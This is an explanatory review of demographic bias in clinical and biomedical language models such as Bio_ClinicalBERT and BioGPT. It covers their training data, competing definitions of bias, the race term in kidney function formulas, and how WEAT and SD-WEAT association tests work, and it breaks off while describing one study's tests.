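# Demographic bias in clinical language models: the evidence on BERT variants and BioGPT

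## Clinical language models and the text they learn from

Clinical and biomedical language models are neural networks that turn medical text into numbers. Researchers train them on hospital notes, research papers or both, and use them for tasks such as assigning diagnosis codes or estimating a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Medical text mentions a patient's sex, race, age or insurance alongside illness, conduct and treatment, so a model that learns which words appear together will learn these associations too. Some are medically sound, such as the link between prostate cancer and men, but others reflect who happened to be in the hospital or how staff wrote about them. In this field, demographic bias means unwanted links between a group and an illness, behaviour or treatment, as well as unwanted differences in how well a model works across patient groups.

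Most of the research concerns small models released between 2019 and 2022, nearly all of them variants of BERT, a 2018 Google model. The evidence is fairly extensive for one variant, Bio_ClinicalBERT, and its close relatives, but limited for BioGPT, a Microsoft model trained on biomedical papers.

### Embeddings, blanks and next words

A language model represents each word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in Bio_ClinicalBERT). Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so one can measure how close two words are. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) compared the nearest neighbours of a few words in a model trained on research papers and a model trained further on hospital notes. The neighbours of "glucose" were "insulin", "exhaustion" and "dioxide" in the first model, and "potassium", "sodium" and "sugar"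 in the second. Potassium and sodium often appear with glucose on lab reports. The neighbours of the everyday words it tested, such as "newspaper", changed little. Training does not separate medical knowledge from habits of writing, so if notes often put a demographic word near a certain illness, the embeddings can pick up that association too.

Older methods gave each word one fixed embedding. BERT and related models compute a word's embedding anew for each sentence, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound have different embeddings.

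These models also break rarer words into pieces. BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 pieces. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) shows that "diabetes" stays whole, but "naloxone", the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, becomes "na-lo-xon-e". This complicates tests that have a model fill in a single blank, because the blank holds only one piece.

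BERT is a masked language model: it learns by filling blanks. Take the sentence "the patient was started on ____". The model computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. It might give "insulin" 0.20 and "heparin" 0.12 (these figures are invented), with the rest spread over thousands of other candidates. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made such blanks at random. They picked 15% of the pieces in each text, replaced most of those with a marker for a blank, swapped some for random pieces and left some alone. For each picked piece the model pays a penalty:

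penalty = −log P(original piece | the text on both sides)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.20 for the original piece gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 0.80 gives a penalty of 0.22. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the total penalty. The penalty depends only on what the writer wrote, not on whether the writer was right or fair.

BioGPT is an autoregressive model, which predicts each word from the words before it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BioGPT*, trained it to minimise

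−Σ log P(wordⱼ | word₁, …, wordⱼ₋₁)

over all its training text. The difference is easiest to see in a sentence like "the patient was started on ____ for a blood clot". A masked model uses "blood clot" to fill the blank. An autoregressive model, at that point in the sentence, has only "the patient was started on" to go by. So a tester can hide a demographic word anywhere in a sentence and ask BERT for it. With BioGPT the tester has to put the demographic word first and look at what follows, or else compare the probabilities of whole sentences.

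All of this is pretraining, which needs only text, not labels. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the user adds a small output layer, supplies labelled examples (such as admission notes marked with whether the patient died in hospital) and trains the whole model a little further. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT for any of their tasks within an hour on one specialised chip. Pretraining takes much longer. Alsentzer and colleagues estimated that theirs took 17 to 18 days on a single graphics card, and gave that as their reason for releasing the resulting models publicly. Because pretrained models are shared, many separate projects start from the same few and take on whatever associations those models contain.

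### The family tree

BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. There are two ways to make a medical version. The first is to continue training BERT on medical text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, did this with papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and kept BERT's vocabulary so that the two models would stay interchangeable. The second is to train a new model from scratch, with a vocabulary drawn from scientific text. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019), in *SciBERT*, did this with a mixture of biomedical and computer science papers, and Gu and colleagues used PubMed abstracts alone to produce PubMedBERT.

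None of these models learned from hospital notes. Alsentzer and colleagues trained BERT and BioBERT further on MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records. They trained one version of each on every kind of note and another on discharge summaries only, making four models. Bio_ClinicalBERT is the BioBERT version trained on all the notes. On a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another, BERT scored 77.6%, BioBERT 80.8%, and both clinical versions of BioBERT 82.7%.

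The hospital notes make up under 5% of the text used to train Bio_ClinicalBERT, although they came last in training. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) count 1.0 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from MIMIC-III, out of 22.3 billion. An odd association in Bio_ClinicalBERT could therefore come from the notes, research papers, Wikipedia or the books, and testing only the finished model cannot show which.

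A second clinical BERT causes a good deal of confusion. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, one of the main studies of bias in this field, did not test Bio_ClinicalBERT. They built their own model by training SciBERT further on MIMIC-III notes. They gave three reasons:

- SciBERT had beaten BioBERT on a number of tasks.
- Earlier clinical models handled the placeholders for names and dates in the notes badly.
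- No earlier clinical model masked whole words at a time. If only part of a word is hidden, the rest gives it away.

Both models learned from the same hospital notes, but their vocabularies differ, and so does the text they learned from before the notes. A result for Zhang's clinical BERT suggests that the same may be true of Bio_ClinicalBERT, but does not establish it. Papers use the name "ClinicalBERT" for three different models: Bio_ClinicalBERT, the version that starts from plain BERT, and another model that Huang and colleagues released in 2019.

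CORe has a more specialised purpose, which is to connect a patient's state on arrival with what happens later. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) gave BioBERT pairs of passages, one from the admission part of a record and one from the discharge part, and trained it to tell whether both came from the same patient. Half the pairs were mismatched. They did the same with medical articles, pairing symptoms with outcomes.

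Li, Wehbe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird* that BERT and its direct descendants accept at most 512 tokens at once, while the average MIMIC-III discharge summary runs to 1,435 words. To handle longer text, they built Clinical-Longformer, starting from Longformer, a general model that accepts 4,096 tokens, and training it further on the MIMIC-III notes.

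Luo and colleagues trained BioGPT from scratch on PubMed titles and abstracts, using the design of OpenAI's GPT-2. It has 347 million weights, compared with 110 million in the standard BERT. They built it to extract relations between drugs and diseases, answer questions about research and write descriptions of biomedical terms. Its training text contained no hospital notes, so any associations it learned about women or Black patients came from how researchers describe study populations in abstracts rather than how clinicians write about their patients.

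The table gives the sizes that the developers report, except for the word count of the MIMIC-III notes, which comes from Gu and colleagues. Some sizes are in words and others in tokens, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Starts from | Text added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | nothing | Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and books (0.8 billion) |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words); some versions add full papers (13.5 billion) |
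| SciBERT | nothing | 1.14 million papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science (3.17 billion tokens) |
| PubMedBERT | nothing | 14 million PubMed abstracts (3.2 billion words) |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | BioBERT | about 2 million MIMIC-III notes (0.5 billion words) |
| Discharge-summary version | BioBERT | MIMIC-III discharge summaries only |
| Zhang's clinical BERT | SciBERT | MIMIC-III notes, leaving out outpatient notes |
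| CORe | BioBERT | 42,498 patient documents, 32,721 of them from MIMIC-III, and 13,434 articles and case reports |
| Clinical-Longformer | Longformer | about 2 million MIMIC-III notes |
| BioGPT | nothing | 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts |

### One hospital in Boston

Every model in the table that was trained on hospital notes was trained mostly or entirely on MIMIC-III, so it matters who is in it. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes records from the intensive care units of a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. The records cover 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns. The median adult was 65.8 years old, men accounted for 55.9% of adult stays, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death in the hospital. These were very sick, mostly older people, and a model trained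 on their notes learns little about routine visits to a family doctor.

Heart and circulatory disease was the main diagnosis in 36.6% of adult stays. Men made up 65.5% of stays in the cardiac surgery unit but only 51.6% in the general medical unit. The text therefore links sex to certain illnesses and operations regardless of anyone's attitudes.

The notes include nursing notes, doctors' progress notes, discharge summaries and reports on scans and heart tracings. Before release, the database's curators removed names, addresses and phone numbers and moved all dates into the 22nd century. Patients over 89 are given ages above 300. The text still includes patients' sex, and their race where the writer mentioned it. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) says that writers mention race only occasionally. Researchers who want the data must take a course on protecting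 research subjects and sign an agreement not to try to identify anyone.

Bias studies usually work with a subset. The largest set that Zhang and colleagues used for prediction had 30,598 records and was 56% male, 81% white, 84% English-speaking and 56% on Medicare. Their smaller set for predicting death in hospital had 15,892 records and nearly the same mix, with 58% on Medicare. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, while Medicaid is the joint federal and state insurance for people with low incomes. Insurance type is therefore partly a stand-in for age and poverty, and a difference between Medicare and Medicaid patients may be a difference between older and younger patients.

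Small patient groups are a practical problem. If 81% of 30,598 records belong to white patients, only about 5,800 belong to all other patients combined, and only a fraction of those end up in the test set. Some groups are almost absent from the data. Van Aken and colleagues found seven mentions of transgender patients in their whole training set.

### What people use these models for

BERT and its variants are encoders, which turn a whole text into embeddings. This suits them to sorting and labelling text more than to writing it. One common use is coding, which means assigning standard diagnosis codes to a record. *Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records* tested models on this task for animals, including a version of ClinicalBERT. Another use is extracting facts, such as whether a patient smokes or what work they do. Hospitals and researchers also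 want to find patients who qualify for a clinical trial, which means searching many notes for a few criteria.

Errors affect care most directly when a model is used to predict risk. van Aken and colleagues used 48,745 admission notes to predict diagnoses, procedures, death in hospital and length of stay, aiming to alert doctors to risks they might miss. Other projects are narrower. *A pre-trained language model approach for triaging surgical patients* compared how well BERT, ClinicalBERT and two other models identified patients who needed only a nurse's phone call as their assessment before an operation. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a systematic review, describes a small model that screens notes for active bleeding to help decide which patients should get treatment to prevent blood clots.

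Large generative models now dominate language technology, but encoders are still used, mainly because they cost less. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the two on non-medical text. For one task with a fixed set of labels, fine-tuned encoders cost about $7 to $11 per million requests, while prompting large models cost between $463 and $2,702 and gave no better results. The difference would matter to a hospital that wants to sort all its stored notes into the same few categories. Sounack and colleagues add that encoders often work alongside large models, finding relevant documents for them to use. Encoders also serve as components of other systems. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* uses Bio_ClinicalBERT to condense each clinical note into 768 numbers, which the rest of the system then combines with the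 patient's other data.

It is less clear that encoders are also more accurate. In *StudyTypeTeller*, SciBERT beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at sorting papers by type of study, but both GPT models are now old. Some generative models are also now small. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 generative models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients. One with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, answered 91.1% correctly, though another with 7 billion answered only 50.4% correctly. Such models need no labelled examples for the task, which *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models* (2026) gives as a main reason to prefer them for finding clinical terms in notes. Encoders still have the advantage when the labels are fixed, the volume of text is high and labelled examples already exist.

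Newer encoders are overtaking the 2019 models. Sounack and colleagues report that Bio_ClinicalBERT scored 25.8 at recognising 14 conditions in long MIMIC-III notes, while the base version of their BioClinical ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, scored 58.1. To avoid depending on one hospital, they gathered 20 clinical datasets from several countries. But MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital, still made up over 95% of their clinical text.

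## What counts as bias when illness itself differs between groups

A model that links prostate cancer to men has learned a medical fact, but most associations in clinical text are harder to judge. To call one a bias, one needs something to compare it with, and there are two obvious candidates: how common the condition really is in each group, and how often it turns up in each group's records. Measured against these, an association in a model can be one of four things:

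- It matches real prevalence, as with prostate cancer and men.
- It matches the hospital's records but not the wider population. If a hospital treats more men than women for a disease that is equally common in both, a model trained on its notes may learn to associate the disease with men.
- It is stronger than either the records or the population would justify.
- It is a stereotype with no medical content. Zhang and colleagues gave SciBERT a sentence adapted from real hospital notes, in which a patient "became belligerent and violent" and was sent to a place that the model had to fill in. For a white or Caucasian patient the model's answer was "hospital". For a Black, African or African American patient it was "prison". No difference in rates of illness could make that right.

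### Some hard cases

Breast cancer shows that even an accurate association can do harm. Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, list it as a women's condition because women account for at least 99% of cases. A high score on their test means that a model associates the disease with women, as expected, but they note that a low score would be preferable to anyone worried about overlooking men with breast cancer. A doctor seeing a man with a lump in his breast needs to know the likely diagnosis, which the 99% figure can't provide because it only describes the sex of people who have breast cancer.

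Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that hypertension is about equally common in men and women, and the MIMIC-III hospital records fit that pattern. Men make up 55.8% of the patients whose discharge notes mention hypertension, but they also account for about the same share of all adult stays in the database.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found the same problem in a large collection of photographs. The collection had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so although men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, they appeared with ovens less often than chance would predict. An earlier measure of bias had treated the 56% as a link between ovens and men. A fair comparison has to allow for the size of each group. Zhang's clinical BERT still favoured male words in sentences about hypertension after a correction for how readily it predicts those words in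 general. The numbers of male and female patients cannot explain that, though men's notes might mention hypertension more often or word it differently.

Insurance has no biological role, but it partly indicates age and poverty. If the note already gives the patient's age, Medicare status adds little, and it may lead the model to a wrong prediction for a 40-year-old who has Medicare because of a disability. Medicaid is harder to judge because it may be the only sign of poverty in the note. Poverty affects health, and it may also affect what care people get. If a model learns to predict fewer procedures for Medicaid patients, that could reflect their medical needs or their access to treatment.

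Even for sex, researchers disagree about which differences between groups a model should reflect. *CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a test of bias in larger models, uses the standard US list of 94,739 diagnosis codes, which marks 3,116 as female-only and 529 as male-only. It treats all the others as neutral, meaning that an unbiased model should show almost no difference between groups. Gray and Wu instead used three levels for conditions that are at least 99 times as common in one sex as in the other, at least three times as common, or at most 1.25 times as common. If women get a condition three times as often as men, a model that links it to women for that reason would be right by Gray and Wu's standard but biased by *CLIMB*'s.

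### Associations, results and harms

Researchers also classify bias by where they measure it. Intrinsic bias is an unwanted association in a model's representations or word probabilities before anyone uses the model for a task, as when the embedding for "woman" is unusually close to the one for "anxiety". Extrinsic bias is an unwanted difference between groups in the model's results on a task, as when it finds a smaller share of the heart attacks in women's notes than in men's.

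Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues introduced this pair of terms in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), which compared fixed word embeddings with systems built on them, such as hate speech detectors. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers now sometimes count a newer model's performance on a task as a property of the model itself, which blurs the boundary. The distinction still matters for chatbots. Zhang, Hou and colleagues note that a model may call a loaded question about women a stereotype even though its word probabilities still contain the association.

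The evidence mostly suggests that intrinsic tests do not predict bias in use, at least for models that people fine-tune. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the application directly. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures across 19 models and found that they do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy test data and mismatched measures. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases in pretrained models can carry over when people steer a model with written instructions, but it also says that earlier work had not shown significant transfer through fine-tuning. Since people usually fine-tune BERT variants, an intrinsic result for Bio_ClinicalBERT is a reason to test any system built on it, but it is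 a poor predictor of that test's result.

Biases also differ in the kind of harm they do. The researcher Kate Crawford described two kinds in a 2017 keynote that Gizmodo reported. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that it exists. The SciBERT sentence about prison is a representational harm even if nobody acts on it. A model that a hospital used to decide who gets a follow-up call would do allocative harm if it passed over patients with poor English.

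In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used this division to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers studying embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by downstream effects they had not measured. Blodgett and colleagues argue that "bias" is always a value judgement, so researchers should state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. They also think representational harms matter in their own right, so nobody should need an imagined effect on hiring or lending to justify studying them.

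Harms in medicine don't fit neatly into the two categories, because much of the concern is about models that work less well for some patients. Blodgett and colleagues count this difference in performance as representational. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 38 studies with a separate category for such differences. In a hospital, they can easily become allocative, since a patient whose illness the model misses may not get treatment.

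### Inherited and amplified bias

A model inherits a bias when it reproduces an association from its training text. It amplifies the bias when its own association is stronger than the one in the text. Wang and Russakovsky measure amplification, for each group and each label, by starting from this difference:

P(model predicts the label | group) − P(label is correct | group)

In one of their examples, 30 of the 40 women in a set of pictures are painting, as are 10 of the 40 men. If a classifier labelled 36 of the women as painting, the difference for women would be 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. The full measure reverses the sign of the difference for any group that has the label less often than chance would predict, so that a positive number always means a stronger association. It then averages the results. A negative average means the model weakens the association in the data. *A Systematic Study of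 Bias Amplification* (2022) cautions that a model with a score of zero can still be biased, because it may be reproducing the bias in the data exactly.

The direction of the prediction matters too. An earlier study had found that a model exaggerated the link between men and keyboards. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data, but 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two directions separately and found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but guessed "man" too often when there was a keyboard. The same distinction applies to clinical tests. Hiding the word "man" or "woman" in a sentence about diabetes tests whether the illness changes the model's guess about sex. It does not test whether the patient's sex changes the model's guess about diabetes, which matters more for diagnosis.

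These measurements are also fragile. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off at which the model labels a person a man so that it predicted men as often as they appeared, and the amplification measured in the earlier study fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They recommend training a model several times and reporting the spread of results, because random differences between training runs affect fairness more than accuracy.

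There is some evidence that clinical models weaken the gender differences in their training data. When van Aken and colleagues changed the stated gender in admission notes, the predicted diagnoses shifted by about a tenth of the difference between genders in the training data. This comparison overstates the weakening, because the test changed only the stated gender and pronouns, while men and women in the records also differ in their symptoms, histories and ages. Those details stayed in the notes, so the model could still reproduce the rest of the gap from them.

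### The case for ignoring demographics

One response to all this is to say that a clinical model should take no notice of who the patient is. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two patients in the same medical state should get the same care.
2. A patient's age, sex, race or insurance is not part of their medical state.
3. So a model's output should not change when only those details change.

Age and sex are medically relevant to a model's predictions. Age raises the risk of many conditions, and van Aken and colleagues treat both age and gender as real risk factors as well as possible sources of discrimination. In their tests, BioBERT gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which makes sense given the differences in anatomy. A model without that knowledge would make worse predictions. It is more plausible that insurance status is medically irrelevant, and whether race is relevant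 has long been disputed.

Under a weaker version of the argument, a model need only predict each illness at the same rate in every group, a standard known as demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues warn that this standard can mislead in healthcare. If an illness is more common in men, a model can meet the standard only by missing some men who have it or wrongly flagging some women who do not.

General research on bias has mostly favoured ignoring group differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, examined 37 sets of bias tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. They use the term difference awareness for the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. To test it, they wrote equal numbers of questions in which the groups should and should not get different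 answers, because a model that always differentiates is no better than one that never does. They also cite medical research which found that models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that take it into account. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) presents equal treatment and difference awareness as complementary, with the choice between them depending on context.

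Wang, Phan and colleagues also distinguish descriptive tests, which cover the world as it is, from normative tests, which cover how it should be. More than half of the test sets they reviewed only recorded which words a model puts together, without specifying which of the two the model should reflect. A clinical fill-in-the-blank test belongs in this group because a sentence such as "this is a 45-year-old ____ with diabetes" does not specify whether the right answer is an equal chance of "man" and "woman", the national ratio or the hospital's.

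### The case for matching real prevalence

The main alternative is to let a model reflect real differences and call it biased only when it departs from them:

1. Some illnesses are more common in some groups.
2. An estimate of a patient's risk is more accurate if it takes this into account.
3. Medical records show how common each illness is in each group.
4. So a model's associations should match the records.

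The third premise is the weak point, because records show only who was diagnosed, and some people who are ill never get a diagnosis. Of the MIMIC-III patients whose discharge notes mention heart disease, 58.7% are men. Zhang and colleagues connect the higher figure for men with earlier research showing that doctors under-diagnose heart disease in women. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 men and 100 women have the disease, and doctors recognise it in 90 of the men and 60 of the women. The records will show 150 cases, 60% of them in men. A model that reproduces the records exactly will appear perfectly accurate when tested on them and show no amplification, but it will treat the disease as one and a half times as common in men. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their measure has this limit, because it treats the patterns in the data as correct.

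The labels researchers use to check predictions have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from billing codes, which the hospital's billing department assigned after each stay. Van Aken and colleagues argue that clinical data contain no real ground truth, because a record shows only one of the courses a patient's care could have taken.

Prevalence figures from outside the hospital help, but they also depend largely on diagnoses, and they vary between populations. Gray and Wu took their figures for Black, Hispanic and white patients from a US report and say that this benchmark is specific to the United States. A model that will only ever be used in one intensive care unit should arguably reflect that unit's mix of patients, but the same associations become a mistake when another hospital uses the model in a family clinic. For age and sex, real prevalence is therefore a better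 standard than ignoring group differences, provided that the figures come from the population the model will serve and somebody has checked them for missed diagnoses.

### Race and the kidney formula

Race is more contested than age or sex because doctors disagree about whether it belongs in medical reasoning. Zhang, Hou and colleagues decided against a list of ethnicity-specific diagnoses, saying there was too little sound evidence to make one without relying on stereotypes. Gray and Wu made such lists, including one of hereditary diseases found among Finns and Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestral populations were at times very small. That list concerns genetic ancestry in fairly specific groups, whereas "Black" and "white" are much broader categories whose meaning changes from place to place.

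The best-known dispute concerns a formula for kidney function. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. For years the formulas also took into account whether the patient was Black because, as the medical news site ConsultantLive explains, studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people. The widely used 2009 formula multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

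Adjusting kidney function results for race could delay a transplant. A Black patient's result of 18 became 20.9 after the adjustment, which put it above the cut-off of 20 for collecting waiting time on the US kidney transplant list. The network that runs the list banned race-based formulas in July 2022 (SRTR, 2024), and from January 2023 it let hospitals claim back the time that Black patients had lost. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (Khazanchi and colleagues, reported by HealthDay, 2026).

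The argument for keeping race in kidney function formulas was accuracy. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests, reports that the 2021 race-free formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in everyone else. A lower estimate speeds up a transplant, but it can also reduce a patient's dose of medicine. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a study of 340 Black patients in early cancer drug trials. Removing the race term raised the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a dose adjustment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. For diabetes drugs, a study of 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones found very little effect. So whether the race term helps or hurts a Black patient depends on which decision the estimate is used to make.

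There is also reason to doubt that creatinine differs by race in a fixed way. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) gives average creatinine levels from two countries. Among American adults, the average was higher in Black people than in others (0.97 against 0.85 milligrams per decilitre). Among healthy South Africans in their twenties, it was lower in Black people than in white people (0.72 against 0.76). The American and South African groups differ in age and health, which limits the comparison, but the results are hard to reconcile with a single multiplier for everyone called Black. Measuring a blood protein called cystatin C offers a way to avoid choosing whether to adjust for race. In the American data, estimates that included it tracked the risk of death better than estimates based on creatinine alone.

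KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes US medicine's move away from race-based formulas, but McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new kidney formula unevenly. Staff wrote the MIMIC-III notes while the old formula's race adjustment was still in use. If a model trained on those notes links Black patients to better kidney function, it may have learned the adjustment rather than a real difference. Van Aken and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that clinical notes often record a patient's ethnicity wrongly.

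## Associations in word vectors: tests of BioBERT and BioGPT

One way to look for intrinsic bias is to measure how close a model's embeddings are to each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats embeddings as arrows and compares their directions. It is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A single similarity is hard to interpret, so researchers compare groups of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the standard method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT adapts a psychological test that times people as they sort words into categories, on the theory that people are faster when they already associate the categories. WEAT uses cosine similarities in place of reaction times.

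### How WEAT works

The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's conditions and women's conditions, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

A positive score means that the condition is closer to the male words. The effect size then compares the two sets of conditions:

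effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y together

Suppose there are only two conditions and two gender words, with these invented similarities:

| Condition | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ovarian cancer | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 |

The two scores are 0.50 apart. Each is 0.25 from their average, so the standard deviation is 0.25 and the effect size is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, the highest possible value.

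Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that with one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2. An effect size of 2 in this test is therefore not evidence of a very strong association. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 would also have given 2, because the division removes all information about how large the differences were.

The effect size becomes more informative with more words. Adding testicular cancer (score 0.10) to the first set and breast cancer (score 0.00) to the second gives averages of 0.15 and −0.15. The standard deviation is then about 0.19 and the effect size is 1.60.

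To get a p-value, the tester redistributes the conditions between X and Y in every possible way, keeping the sets equal in size. The p-value is the share of these splits that separate the sets more strongly than the real one does. Four conditions, two in each set, allow six splits. None separates the sets more strongly than the real split here, so the p-value is 0. But a random split would separate them equally strongly one time in six, so four conditions are too few to support a claim of significance. Six conditions in each set allow 924 splits, which makes the p-value much more useful.

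The choice of attribute words also matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0. They also proved that, for two older embedding methods, WEAT can show a bias in a neutral word because one attribute word is more common than the other in the training text. That proof doesn't cover BERT or BioGPT, but the problem with one-word sets comes from the test's arithmetic and applies to any model.

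WEAT is also a relative measure. If a model placed every illness closer to words for men by the same amount, the two sets of conditions would not differ and the test would detect no bias.

A high WEAT score does not necessarily indicate prejudice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. But when they scored the names of 50 occupations in a similar way, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each job. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* recounts that WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings reproduce known human associations, and that researchers only later began using it to predict bias.

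### From one comparison to a hundred

WEAT needs exactly two attribute sets, which makes it awkward for race or age. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, proposed a variant called SD-WEAT. The tester pools all the attribute words, draws four at random, splits them into two sets of two and calculates the WEAT effect size. The tester does this 100 times, and the SD-WEAT score is the standard deviation (SD) of the 100 effect sizes.

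If the pool holds "man", "he", "woman" and "she", and the model has learned which cancers affect which sex, a draw that puts "man" and "he" against "woman" and "she" gives a large positive effect size. Swapping the two sides gives an equally large negative one, and putting "man" and "woman" against "he" and "she" gives one closer to zero. The average over many draws will be near zero whatever the model has learned, so the method uses the spread. It doesn't need two predefined groups of attribute words, so the pool can hold words for three racial groups or five age groups.

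However, the score does not show the direction of an association. If a model reversed the facts, linking prostate cancer to women and ovarian cancer to men, every effect size would change sign but the spread would stay the same. The draws are also a crude way to measure gender. Only about one in seven draws from the pool of eight male and eight female words compares two male words with two female ones. In more than a third of draws, both sets contain the same number of male words. Some of the spread may therefore come from other differences, such as the age difference between "boy" and "man".

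The p-value differs from WEAT's as well. Gray and colleagues ran the same conditions against random words from a dictionary, in 100 batches of 100 tests, and calculated the spread in each batch. They then worked out:

z = (SD-WEAT score − average spread with random words) / standard deviation of those spreads

A high z gives a low p-value. A significant result therefore means that gender words separate the two sets of conditions more than random words do, though the separation may still be small.

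SD-WEAT does have one clear advantage. When Gray and colleagues trained several kinds of embedding repeatedly, SD-WEAT scores varied less between runs than WEAT scores did. They also found that the two methods agreed well on GloVe, an older model with fixed embeddings, with a correlation of 0.786 across ten standard tests.

The agreement between WEAT and SD-WEAT was much weaker for BioBERT. On one test of how European American and African American names associate with pleasant and unpleasant words, WEAT gave an effect size of 1.13 (p < 0.001), while the SD-WEAT result was not significant. On a test of whether mental or physical illnesses are closer to words for temporary or permanent things, the effect size was 0.01 with WEAT and a significant 0.59 with SD-WEAT. So a BioBERT result can depend heavily on which version of the test the researcher uses.

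### Seven tests of six models

In 2025, Gray and Wu of the US Food and Drug Administration applied SD-WEAT to medical conditions. This is the main study of bias in BioGPT. They compared BioGPT and BioBERT with four other models: GloVe, BERT, GPT-2 and LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legislation, court cases and contracts. They expected LegalBERT to show little bias, and BioGPT to resemble BioBERT because both were trained on PubMed.

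They built seven tests. For conditions that mainly affect one sex, they started from a Wikipedia article on sex differences in medicine and confirmed the ratios in government or peer-reviewed sources. For conditions that affect both sexes about equally, they took a general list of illnesses and searched Google for male and female rates. A fourth test used the ten drug side effects most strongly linked to each sex in an earlier study of side-effect reports. The sixteen gender words, such as "he", "son", "she" and "daughter", came from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues.

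Two tests concerned ethnicity. One compared Finnish hereditary diseases with Ashkenazi Jewish ones. The other used US illness rates to divide conditions into two groups, according to whether the excess over the white rate was larger for Black people, as with sickle-cell anaemia, or for Hispanic people. Its pool of attribute words covered Black, Hispanic and white people. The seventh test was a control that combined the sex-specific conditions with these racial words, between which there should be no association.

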